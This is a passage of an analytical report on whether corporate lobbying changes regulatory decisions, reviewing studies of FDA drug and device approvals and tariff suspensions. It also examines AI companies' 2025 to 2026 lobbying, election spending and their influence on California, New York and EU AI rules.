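None of this shows officials changing their decisions. To look for such changes, researchers have compared drafts of regulations with the final versions. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments before it settles the final one. In a 2006 study, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the 30 or so rules they concerned. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters asked for and did not do the same for other commenters. This tendency was stronger when business sent a larger share of the comments.

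Anyone can submit comments, so this evidence is more about the influence of arguments than of access. Meetings happen later, when a White House office reviews the more significant rules and hears from groups that ask to see it. In a 2015 study of more than 1,500 rules that had gone through this review, Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee found that rules were more likely to change there if groups had lobbied, and more likely still if only business groups had. Public interest groups that lobbied alone had no such success. Brian Libgober studied the Federal Reserve's meetings with firms about its rules and, like Brown and Huang, used share prices to judge who gained. He also found that the firms that took part did better.

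The results of all these studies could have other explanations. Business comments may persuade officials because they contain the engineering data, and a rule that attracts a dozen meetings probably already has problems, so reviewers might have changed it without the meetings. Haeder and Yackee corrected statistically for groups choosing which rules to fight, but how well this works depends on whether their model captures the reasons for those choices.

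Some researchers have long doubted that any of this matters much. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues through Washington and found that each side's resources only weakly predicted who won. On most of the issues, policy did not change at all during the study. Surveys of research on campaign money have found similarly weak evidence of influence. One, which Kalla and Broockman cite, found that more than three-quarters of the evidence was inconclusive or contrary to the expected effect.

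Weak results of this kind have several possible causes. Money often turns up on both sides. It is also a poor gauge of what a group has to offer. In 2000 American agribusiness got $22 billion in subsidies after giving less than $3.7 million to campaigns, an absurd return if the donations had bought the subsidies. But the sector also included about 4 million voters, and Bombardini and Trebbi had estimated that politicians spend up to $400 to win a vote. If farm votes count as part of the payment, each dollar brought in

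$22 billion / ($3.7 million + 4 million × $400) ≈ $13.70

which is still generous but no longer ridiculous. A researcher who counted only the cheques would have missed almost the whole of the farmers' influence.

Firms that want nothing to change have an advantage. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that firms often lobby to block a proposal, and when they succeed there is no change in the law for a researcher to find. An applicant under approval regulation is in the opposite position because its product stays off the market until officials act, although its established rivals may be content with inaction. Baumgartner's finding that the status quo is hard to change is therefore only partly reassuring about such a system.

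### Why lobbied cases are different

Firms consider the likely result when they choose where to lobby, so comparing approval rates with and without lobbying can mislead. Suppose 100 firms apply to the authority that approves infusion pumps. Sixty have strong applications and a 90 percent chance of approval, so they do not lobby. The other forty have weak applications and a 50 percent chance, so they all lobby, which raises their chance by ten points. An analyst who compares the groups finds that 60 percent of the lobbied pumps are approved, against 90 percent of the rest, and wrongly concludes that lobbying does harm. Now suppose instead that lobbying has no effect, but all the firms with strong applications lobby and the others cannot afford to. The same comparison would suggest that lobbying raises the chance of approval by 40 points.

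Kang (2016) traced 538 energy policy proposals through one Congress. Only 1 percent of the proposals that nobody lobbied on became law, against 24 percent of those that two or more of the four industry coalitions lobbied on. Kang then modeled how the coalitions decide where to spend, and estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of passing by between 0.02 and 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 8 percent. Nearly all of the raw gap came from the kind of proposal that attracts lobbyists.

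Lobbying could still have been a good investment, since the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to the industry, which makes a 0.4-point effect worth about $2 million. But Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that such a small effect may mean the model has left something out. The estimate depends on the model, and the raw comparison ignores the firms' choices.

*Two Faces of Corporate Lobbying* (Kim, Kim and Unsal, 2016) studied the largest drug and health companies on the US stock market from 1998 to 2013 and found that those that lobbied had a 67.3 percent higher chance of getting FDA approval for a new drug. The study controlled for size, research spending and other company features. But it matched approvals to only 80 of its 582 firms, and its industry category also covers health care and medical equipment. Much of the lobbying was about bills in Congress, not individual applications.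 The higher chance of approval could reflect influence on reviewers, but it could also arise because companies with promising drugs nearing a decision have more reason to lobby than those with nothing to submit.

Another result from the same study suggests that lobbying may also give firms early information. In the two weeks before an approval, insiders at the companies that lobbied bought unusually large amounts of their companies' shares. They seem to have had some idea of what was coming, but the study can't establish whether it came from lobbyists, ordinary dealings with the agency or the companies' own trial data. Still, a firm that learns early how officials are leaning can plan its launch, fundraising or next submission accordingly, even if the officials never change their minds.

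### Telling facts from favours

When officials decide in a firm's favor after a meeting, it is hard to tell from the decision alone whether they learned something from the firm or were returning a favor. Researchers for a while tried to separate the two by the kind of money a firm spent, treating campaign contributions as payment (the exchange channel) and lobbyists' fees as the cost of delivering facts (the information channel). This does not work well, because a donation can also show a politician how much a firm cares about an issue, and a lobbying firm can later reward an official with a job.

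Whom lobbyists visit doesn't settle what contact gets a firm either. Hall and Deardorff observe that lobbyists mostly visit their friends, which seems to suggest that they provide information, or at least help with the work, rather than buy support. But Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, objects that outsiders usually can't be sure who counts as a friend, and that inferences from allies and opponents are ambiguous.

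Lobbyists' careers are better evidence. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tracked lobbyists when members of Congress changed committees. A lobbyist who sells expertise in health policy should stay with health when her favourite legislator moves to defence, whereas one who sells the relationship should follow him. Many followed, and former members of Congress were especially likely to. Some lobbyists did have real expertise in a subject and earned a premium for it, but the premium did not rise when Congress took more interest in that subject. Connections seem to have been worth more than knowledge. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because a legislator new to defence may listen to an old acquaintance whose word he has learned to trust, in which case the connection is how the information reaches him.

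Italy offers a clearer case of exchange. Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister three times while also owning the television company Mediaset. DellaVigna and colleagues found that while he was in office, companies in heavily regulated industries moved advertising to his channels and away from others. The firms were apparently paying for goodwill, since advertisements don't inform a prime minister about policy, and the sums ran to hundreds of millions of euros. As Bombardini and Trebbi present it, the study has stronger evidence about what the firms hoped to buy than about the leniency they may have received.

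The best evidence that firms influence officials by giving them information comes from US tariff suspensions. American companies that import a chemical or a component can ask Congress to suspend the tariff on it for two or three years. The request goes into a bill, and the US International Trade Commission then sends domestic producers of similar goods a questionnaire asking whether they object. Congress later passes the successful bills as one package. Researchers can study a firm's message separately from its money because a producer can object on the questionnaire without spending anything on politics.

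*Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2010), an early version of the study, covers 1,408 such bills from 1999 to 2006. Of these bills, 17 percent drew an objection and Congress granted 79 percent. In about two-thirds of the contested cases, the objectors had spent no money on politics. In a later version (2013), each objecting firm that did not lobby still reduced a bill's chance of success by about 19 percentage points, and each one that also lobbied reduced it by about 42. The published article, *Information and Legislative Bargaining* (2018), reports that a voiced objection had a significantly larger effect than lobbying by either side.

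This is hard to reconcile with the standard model of exchange, in which politicians sell protection to industries that contribute. Under that model, Congress should suspend the tariff at least as readily when a domestic producer pays nothing as when there is no domestic producer. Ludema and colleagues think the objections worked because legislators did not know who would suffer from a suspension. A firm that bothered to object must have expected some harm, and one that also paid for lobbyists must have expected more.

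The economists also had to correct for selection. Producers might keep quiet about bills that were certain to pass, to avoid annoying a company that could object to their own request next time. Objections would then cluster on weak bills and look more powerful than they were. So the economists looked for factors that affected a firm's readiness to object but not the merits of the bill, such as whether it had objected to other bills in the past. In the 2010 version, this correction reduces the estimated effect of an objector that did not lobby from 18 points to about 13, which is still large. The economists could not observe requests that companies never made because they expected to lose.

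Two features of the case limit what we can conclude from it. First, the information was partly political, since a representative who hears a factory's objection learns about jobs and votes as well as the market. Legislators may therefore have been protecting themselves rather than the public interest. Second, the objectors did not need a meeting, because a public agency asked them all the same question and passed on the answers. If officials mainly need facts from firms, they can sometimes collect them with a questionnaire, which also reaches companies that have no lobbyist.

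### Drug companies go over the reviewers' heads

Information ought to matter most in drug approval, where companies hold the trial data and career scientists at the FDA read it. The industry's traditional advice was to leave the agency to its work, though lobbyists sometimes pressed senior officials, as Biogen did over an Alzheimer's drug. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (Payne and Lawrence, 2026) reports that since Trump returned to office, companies have begun to plan political campaigns around individual applications. The article, published by the health news site STAT, draws on ten people, including lobbyists, FDA officials and an executive. Plans that used to deal with trial design now include an approach to the White House or the top of the health department, often with a suggestion of how an approval could count as a win for the president.

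Three lobbying firms close to the White House took in nearly $11.7 million from drug companies in 2025, up from $2.2 million the year before. The sector's total lobbying spending rose proportionally much less, from $391 million to $452 million, though this was still its largest annual increase on record. Some of the newly hired firms know little about FDA procedure. Their clients seem to be paying for the kind of connections whose value Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated in the Senate.

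Eli Lilly had received three vouchers for fast reviews in return for agreeing with the White House to cut the prices of its weight-loss drugs. Four FDA officials told the reporters that Lilly's staff repeatedly brought up that deal in meetings about another product, a multidose injector that had no voucher, while pressing for a quicker decision. The commissioner's office also kept asking how the review was going. The FDA approved the injector in January 2026. The health department says the decision reflected the consensus of the career scientists who reviewed it, and Lilly says it supports the agency taking the time it needs. Both statements could be true even if the pressure sped up the decision.

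Some of the new lobbying comes from companies whose applications are in trouble, as expected from the selection problem. Disc Medicine hired its first lobbying firm in January and had received an unfavourable FDA decision by late February. A simple tally will count the next decision on its application as a success or failure for lobbying, whatever the lobbyists contributed. Several lobbyists said that their clients wanted protection from an unstable agency that had lost experienced staff, not approval for poor drugs. One said it was unclear whether the new approach had worked, and a White House official called coming to the White House "still a bad bet".

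In February 2026 the FDA told Moderna that it would not review the company's application for a new flu vaccine. Moderna's lobbyists complained to the White House, and within weeks the agency agreed to review it. The company and the vaccine had not changed, so better data or a longer record with the agency don't obviously explain the reversal. Politico and CNN reported that the White House had stepped in, which a spokesman denied. Officials may also have reconsidered for their own reasons or because of pressure from elsewhere. If the lobbying worked, it got Moderna only a review, and the FDA's scientists could still reject the vaccine.

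## What has AI companies' lobbying changed so far?

AI developers hire lobbyists, as drug companies do, and it is just as hard to tell which results are due to the lobbying. In California, New York and Brussels, lawmakers and officials weakened draft rules for developers, often in ways that a large developer had requested. The clearest evidence of influence comes from a California senator, who said that he had changed his bill to meet the concerns of Anthropic and other companies. The governor then vetoed the bill. AI companies have also lost some expensive fights, several of them against each other.

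### What the companies spend

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Spending kept rising in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same months, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

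The second quarter is more useful for comparing individual companies. The figures for the larger companies come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The last row comes from Reflection AI's disclosure (2026). Reflection is a New York startup that builds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

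| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| Reflection AI | $0.29 million |

Meta spent about twenty times as much on lobbying as Reflection, and Anthropic about seven times as much. The gap in AI lobbying alone is probably smaller, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on children's safety, antitrust and much else. POGO seems to count differently from Issue One, so their figures can't be combined into one series. POGO's total implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million.

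Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists that quarter. Reflection had one, but she reported contacting the NSA, the Commerce Department, the State Department, the White House and both chambers of Congress, on subjects that included Executive Order 14409. A small developer could therefore at least contact the offices that matter most to a release. Companies don't have to report how senior the officials were or how often lobbyists met them.

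The disclosures also miss much of what this kind of approval depends on. Federal law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, so a chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary usually goes unreported. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, in the quarter when Commerce shut down its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But the quarter began ten weeks before the order, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $1.97 million was spent on getting Fable back.

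### Election money on both sides

According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Most of this went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such money, writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but the AI companies' election results are poor evidence for that.

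Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). *AI Boom on K Street* (Sludge, 2026) reported that Meta's own groups planned in February to spend $65 million.

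The two main networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, gives a lower total of $21.3 million. Bores came second, so Leading the Future kept its most prominent opponent out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share its views on regulation.

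After the primary, the industry's groups became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network also lost. According to Stan, AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats in all. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

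These results cannot show how much the money affected votes, because Democrats won both chambers comfortably and many of those Republicans would have lost anyway. Spending on safe seats could instead win access, because candidates who don't need help still remember who offered it, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get meetings with more senior people. Fear of an expensive campaign against them may also discourage legislators from writing bills like the RAISE Act, which would be hard to detect because those bills would never be introduced.

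### What researchers have studied

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies try to capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category that includes lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which firms influence research by funding it, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put some goals far above others.

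The interviews record what informed people believed, so they cannot establish that any company changed a policy. They also predate the super PACs, the first state laws on frontier models and the negotiated releases of 2026. Direct access has grown since then. Issue One points out that the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Oracle's chairman and Marc Andreessen now sit on a White House advisory council on AI, which gives them a regular way to influence the agenda without a lobbyist.

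Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one part of the information channel. If companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, their public comments should contain a lot of it. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract every source cited in them. They then compared types of commenters, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and proposals.

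Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of all self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 commenters, ten of which were businesses.

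Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a means of information capture, but they say companies have stronger channels, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. At least two explanations fit their data. Companies may rely less on evidence than their calls for evidence-based policy suggest, or they may keep their best evidence for private briefings, where officials can question them and rivals can't read it. The researchers counted citations and did not examine whether agencies changed anything in response. Their business category also includes many firms that do not develop AI models.

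Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can influence regulation through the safety tools they build. They analyse examples and do not estimate effects. Some tools help a company argue that existing law does not apply to it. For instance, a company that trains a model on data that never leave users' phones can say that it never collected the data. Other practices, such as companies' own evaluations of their models, can shift regulators' attention from binding rules to voluntary standards that the industry controls. The September accord, under which each signer hires its own auditor, came a year later and fits this description well.

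A useful safety practice and a diversion can look the same from outside. Evaluations find real dangers, and officials would know less without them. The important question is whether a voluntary practice replaces a legal duty or becomes one. The state laws made the voluntary practice a legal duty, but a much smaller one than the sponsors had first proposed.

### From draft to final text

| Text | Earlier version | Later version |
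|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models; fines possible before any harm | No new agency; fines only after harm or under an imminent threat |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits; large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines up to $30 million | No such ban; published safety plans and incident reports; fines up to $3 million |
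| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that makers of the most capable models must always assess | A shorter fixed list without discrimination |

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That July, Anthropic wrote to the legislature offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company asked them to drop the proposed new agency and to punish companies after they caused harm instead of policing their precautions beforehand. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and partly met the other request. He said he had not adopted everything Anthropic asked for but believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

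This is the strongest evidence that an AI company changed a bill, because the request is dated, the change matches it and the sponsor explained the change himself. But other critics had made similar objections and Wiener needed votes in the Assembly, so the request may not have been the only cause. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed, while Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, as its opponents wanted, but the reason he gave was not mainly theirs. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

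The similarity between SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law does not show that the company wrote the bill. Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, the same week that Anthropic published its proposal, and the two shared many elements. But in June a group of experts had already recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom had appointed the group after vetoing Wiener's last bill, so Wiener had good reason to follow its advice, and he said he was doing so. Large developers had also been publishing safety plans voluntarily for some time, so all the proposals drew on the same practice.

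In September lawmakers removed the audits from the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it within days. Technology companies had fought similar audits in other states, so the change matched what the industry wanted, but no lawmaker appears to have said publicly who asked for it. In August OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law, which Newsom signed in September, grants a little of this. California may accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents in place of its own, but signing a voluntary agreement does not exempt a developer from the state's rules.

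New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that it looked too broad and could burden smaller companies. Industry groups lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing much of it with California's text. In December she signed the original version after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

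Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California. The companies had also asked for uniform rules, and one set of obligations is cheaper to follow than two. She also faced pressure from Washington, where President Trump ordered the Justice Department that same month to challenge state AI laws in court. The bill's sponsor in the state senate, Andrew Gounardes, claimed victory over technology companies that had tried to kill it. He had a point, because the deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The governor's talks with the companies were private, so the public record establishes that the changes followed lobbying and suited the companies, but not that she would have signed the stronger bill without the lobbying.

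### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice describes one accepted way of meeting them. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand participants. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had privileged access. The chairs met model developers in separate workshops, while campaigners, publishers and small firms mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could submit questions or vote on those from others.

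The European Commission was open about the workshops. It explained publicly that the chairs needed to hear from developers in each round because the code is mainly addressed to them, and said it would share minutes of those sessions with all the participants. The Act itself gives developers the leading role and civil society groups a supporting one. Both sides therefore accept that large developers had more access, but they disagree about whether this was fair. The Commission's explanation gives a reason for including developers, but not for excluding others who could have challenged what they said.

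The third draft of the code dropped discrimination from the fixed list of risks, which matched the industry's wish for a narrower code. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The drafters may have had a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risk as a danger specific to the most capable models, and weak models can discriminate too. The drafters kept the shorter list in the final code but told developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

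The companies did not win everything in Brussels either. The code still requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions. Google signed but complained that the code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the workshops did not let the industry write its own rules, although a code that suited OpenAI or Google could still have displeased Meta.

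Space War reports that the technology industry's annual spending on European lobbying has risen 55 percent since 2021, to €151 million, and that the French developer Mistral has taken its own 22-point plan to Brussels.

### Congress and the White House

The American companies that want one national rulebook have failed twice to get Congress to block state AI laws. Trump's December order gave them part of what they wanted without a vote. The calls that reportedly led him to postpone the frontier-model order in May 2026 suggest that a few well-placed contacts can influence a president more than millions of dollars can influence a legislature. But the order he signed in June had several possible causes, and reporters know of the calls only from unnamed sources.

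This access did not protect anyone from the restrictions that followed. Late that month Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, called for a "formal process" to replace ad hoc licences for single products. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, reports that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. The framework that followed remains unpublished, so companies still lack the predictable rules they asked for.

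The new Congress may obtain some of the missing evidence. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Democratic-led committees to start demanding documents in January on how the Commerce Department licensed exports of AI chips, and to ask whether industry pressure influenced the decisions. It also expects them to examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards a White House ballroom. If the committees obtain notes of meetings between companies and officials, researchers could compare what companies asked for in private with what officials then did.

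## Does access favour large incumbents over smaller developers?

A startup such as Reflection AI can contact the relevant offices, but it is harder to tell whether officials would clear its models as quickly as a larger rival's, because they have handled very few AI releases. The FDA has handled hundreds of new drugs, and large companies have got theirs approved sooner than smaller ones, though researchers disagree about why.

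### Large drug companies waited less

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, followed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Earlier academic studies had covered only approved drugs. Carpenter's team also included drugs that had failed or were still under review, counting the time each had waited without approval. Leaving those drugs out cut large companies' estimated advantage in approval speed by more than half, presumably because small companies' applications fail more often.

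After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from companies with yearly sales above $13.4 billion and 15 percent of those from small companies. For the 459 drugs with available sales figures, a company with sales of $5.8 billion could expect approval about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion. The expected gap between the smallest and largest companies was two years.

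The study's first explanation, from Carpenter's mathematical model, is that reviewers have fewer doubts about a company they already know. Going from one submission to thirty was associated with a wait 15 to 18 months shorter. Controlling for past submissions reduced the effect of company size by 31 percent, and controlling for mergers as well reduced it by up to 55 percent. Merged companies, which bring the agency two track records instead of one, waited about seven months less.

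The second explanation, also from the model, is that patients press less hard once they have a drug that works. Fundraising and campaigning for AIDS drugs declined after the agency approved AZT in 1987. Later AIDS drugs, some of them arguably better, took longer to get approved, at least until 1992. On average, the tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first. Large companies benefit when theirs is the first drug for a disease. Carpenter and colleagues think large companies may also be better at choosing diseases with well-organised patients, and at working with patient groups.

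The researchers conclude that these mechanisms together account for as much as 70 percent of the large companies' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30 to 55 percent. But the estimate for patient pressure compares results from 247 drugs with results from 184, the only ones with data on patient groups, so the difference in samples may explain part of the change. In one of the fullest models, which adjusts for past submissions, type of disease, the company's age and the party in power, company size mattered at least as much as it had before any adjustment.

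The results also changed after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Allowing for submissions and mergers removed 63 percent of the size effect for drugs submitted before then but only 7 percent for later drugs, so familiarity explains the older data much better.

### Did political clout play a part?

Carpenter and colleagues used lobbying spending to test for clout, but yearly figures began only in 1997. They applied the totals for 1997 and 1998 to the whole period back to 1979, and companies that had merged or disappeared before 1997 were left out of this part of the study. They justified this by noting that a company's spending in one year predicted its spending in the next almost perfectly, which is weak support for applying 1997 figures to a year as distant as 1981.

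The totals also covered lobbying on every subject, and the researchers note that most drug-industry lobbying has nothing to do with individual reviews. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller. Heavier lobbying was associated with shorter reviews, but once the researchers controlled for past submissions, none of their lobbying measures had an effect distinguishable from zero. However, companies also get meetings through their submissions, so this control may have removed some of the effect of access.

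Other results in the study are stronger evidence against the clout explanation because they do not depend on the lobbying figures. Older companies, which should have the best connections, waited longer than younger ones. Large companies were no more likely than small ones to get a priority rating, which the FDA assigns before a review begins. Foreign companies, which have less political weight in Washington, did no worse than American ones. Carpenter and colleagues found "no consistent support" for the clout explanation, which leaves room for influence their measures missed. They also point out that influence may work earlier, when companies decide whether to submit a drug.

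Even if clout played no part, an incumbent would still gain from familiarity. A newcomer cannot buy a record of thirty submissions, and when the FDA approves one of its drugs late, the newcomer loses sales that the incumbent may take.

### Lobbying the device reviewers

*Regulatory Balancing Acts*, by Grandy, Andrus and colleagues, examines FDA approvals of medical devices from 2002 to 2021. It uses a more direct measure of lobbying, which is whether each company had lobbied the FDA itself. On average, companies that lobbied got their devices approved sooner.

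The researchers report the effect as a time ratio, the expected wait with lobbying divided by the expected wait without it. In one version of their model the ratio is 0.857, so the expected wait is about 14 percent shorter with lobbying. A device that would otherwise wait 66 days, the average before the pandemic, would wait about 57.

The ratio applies to companies that have not had a recent product recall. For a company that has, the model supplies a second number to multiply by. If a company recalled a product in the 270 days before it applied, that number is 1.127, and

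0.857 × 1.127 ≈ 0.966

so lobbying shortens the wait by only about 3 percent. The table does the same multiplication for several versions of the model. The FDA sorts recalls into classes. Class I recalls involve a reasonable chance of serious injury or death, Class II recalls involve temporary or reversible harm, and Class III recalls involve products that break the rules but are unlikely to hurt anyone.

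| Recalls counted | Time ratio for lobbying without such a recall | Multiplier after such a recall | Time ratio for lobbying after such a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, within 270 days | 0.857 | 1.127 | 0.966 |
| Any, within a year | 0.853 | 1.132 | 0.966 |
| Class I (most dangerous) | 0.919 | 0.958 | 0.880 |
| Class II | 0.873 | 1.106 | 0.966 |
| Class III (mildest) | 0.885 | 1.439 | 1.274 |

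After most recalls, the benefit of lobbying nearly disappears. It reverses only after Class III recalls, when companies that lobbied waited about 27 percent longer than companies that did not. After Class I recalls, there was no statistically significant difference in waiting time between the two groups.

*Regulatory Balancing Acts* offers a reputational explanation for this. Reviewers can get into trouble for approving too quickly or too slowly, and a company that stays in touch reassures them that it has found and dealt with the foreseeable risks. After a recall that reassurance looks misplaced, and reviewers become more careful. If this is right, the most dangerous recalls, Class I, should have done the most damage, but they did not. Grandy and colleagues answer that Class I recalls, at about 3 percent of observations, were too rare for a good test. But Class III recalls were nearly as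 rare, at about 4 percent, and produced the largest effect. Either the theory leaves something out, or that large effect is partly chance.

The 14 percent figure also depends on what else is in the model. One version lets the effect of lobbying vary with how many breakthrough patents a company has, meaning patents among the 1 percent most cited in the industry. For a company with no such patents, lobbying cut the wait by about 7 percent, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Each breakthrough patent added roughly another 3 percent. With looser definitions of a breakthrough, the cut for a company without one fell to between 4 and 6 percent.

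Another version of the analysis considers whether a company had a seat on an FDA committee, which is a form of access. Lobbying shortened the wait by about 2 percent for companies without a seat and by about 15 percent for companies with one. The evidence for that difference is weaker than researchers usually accept, but it is consistent with the patent results. Lobbying seems to help companies most when they already have a strong reputation or a committee seat, and few newcomers have either.

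Companies in trouble have more reason to lobby, which could make lobbying look less useful than it is. Grandy and colleagues therefore used an instrument, an outside factor that changes how much a company lobbies but should have no bearing on the quality of its devices. They measured the effect of only the part of the lobbying that this factor predicts. In a linear version of this analysis, lobbying brought approval forward by about 39 days.

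The 39-day estimate is more than half the average wait and about four times what the 14 percent figure implies. Its margin of error is wide, from about 11 days to about 66. The researchers prefer the time-ratio models, which suit data on waiting times, and ran the linear version mainly to check that their instrument was strong enough. The instrument passed those tests, but no test can prove that it is unrelated to device quality. If it is related, the 39-day estimate may be too high.

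The device results may also be a poor guide to products that are new to reviewers. The FDA has a special route for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. For a company that had taken one device through that route, the ratio for lobbying works out at about 1.06, so lobbying no longer helped. Former regulators and industry lobbyists told the researchers that contact was useful when it cleared up uncertainty but could backfire when it looked like pressure or played down a safety concern. This suggests that lobbying in this field works largely by giving reviewers information.

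### Speed or breadth

Companies can lobby the agency over how broad an approval is, such as which patients a drug may be sold for, as well as how long it takes. Barber and Diestre (2019), in *Pushing for speed or scope?*, studied 540 new drug applications from 1998 to 2015 and found that companies that lobbied for a faster review got narrower approvals, while those that lobbied for a broader approval waited longer. Strong patents made a company more likely to press for breadth, since it had less reason to fear a rival reaching the market first. Companies with weak patents were more likely to press for speed.

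Comparing waiting times can therefore miss favourable treatment. A large company that waits three months longer than a small one may still have done better if its drug can be sold to twice as many patients. Comparing release dates for AI models has the same problem. Mythos 5 came back into use within weeks, which would count as a quick clearance, but only for American organisations that the government had approved.

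### The fixed cost of engagement

Suppose a regulator is scrupulously fair and gives every applicant the same chance to talk. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 39 days, which come from the linear estimate for devices. Engaging with the regulator costs $400,000 for lawyers, engineers and travel, and it saves 39 days. It pays only for a product that earns more than

$400,000 / 39 ≈ $10,300 a day

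in profit. Birch's infusion pump earns $100,000 a day, so Birch spends $400,000 to gain $3.9 million. Cedar's pump earns $4,000 a day. Engagement would bring Cedar only $156,000, so it stays at home and waits 39 days longer. The regulator has done nothing wrong, and an outsider who compared the two files would still see the larger company getting faster treatment.

The number of products matters as well as their size. If the same team can handle ten of Birch's applications in a year, the cost per product drops to $40,000, and engagement pays for itself on any product that earns more than about $1,000 a day. A company with one product must recover the whole cost from it. If the true saving is closer to nine and a half days, which is 14 percent of the average wait, the break-even point for a single product rises to about $42,000 a day, and even fewer small companies can justify the expense.

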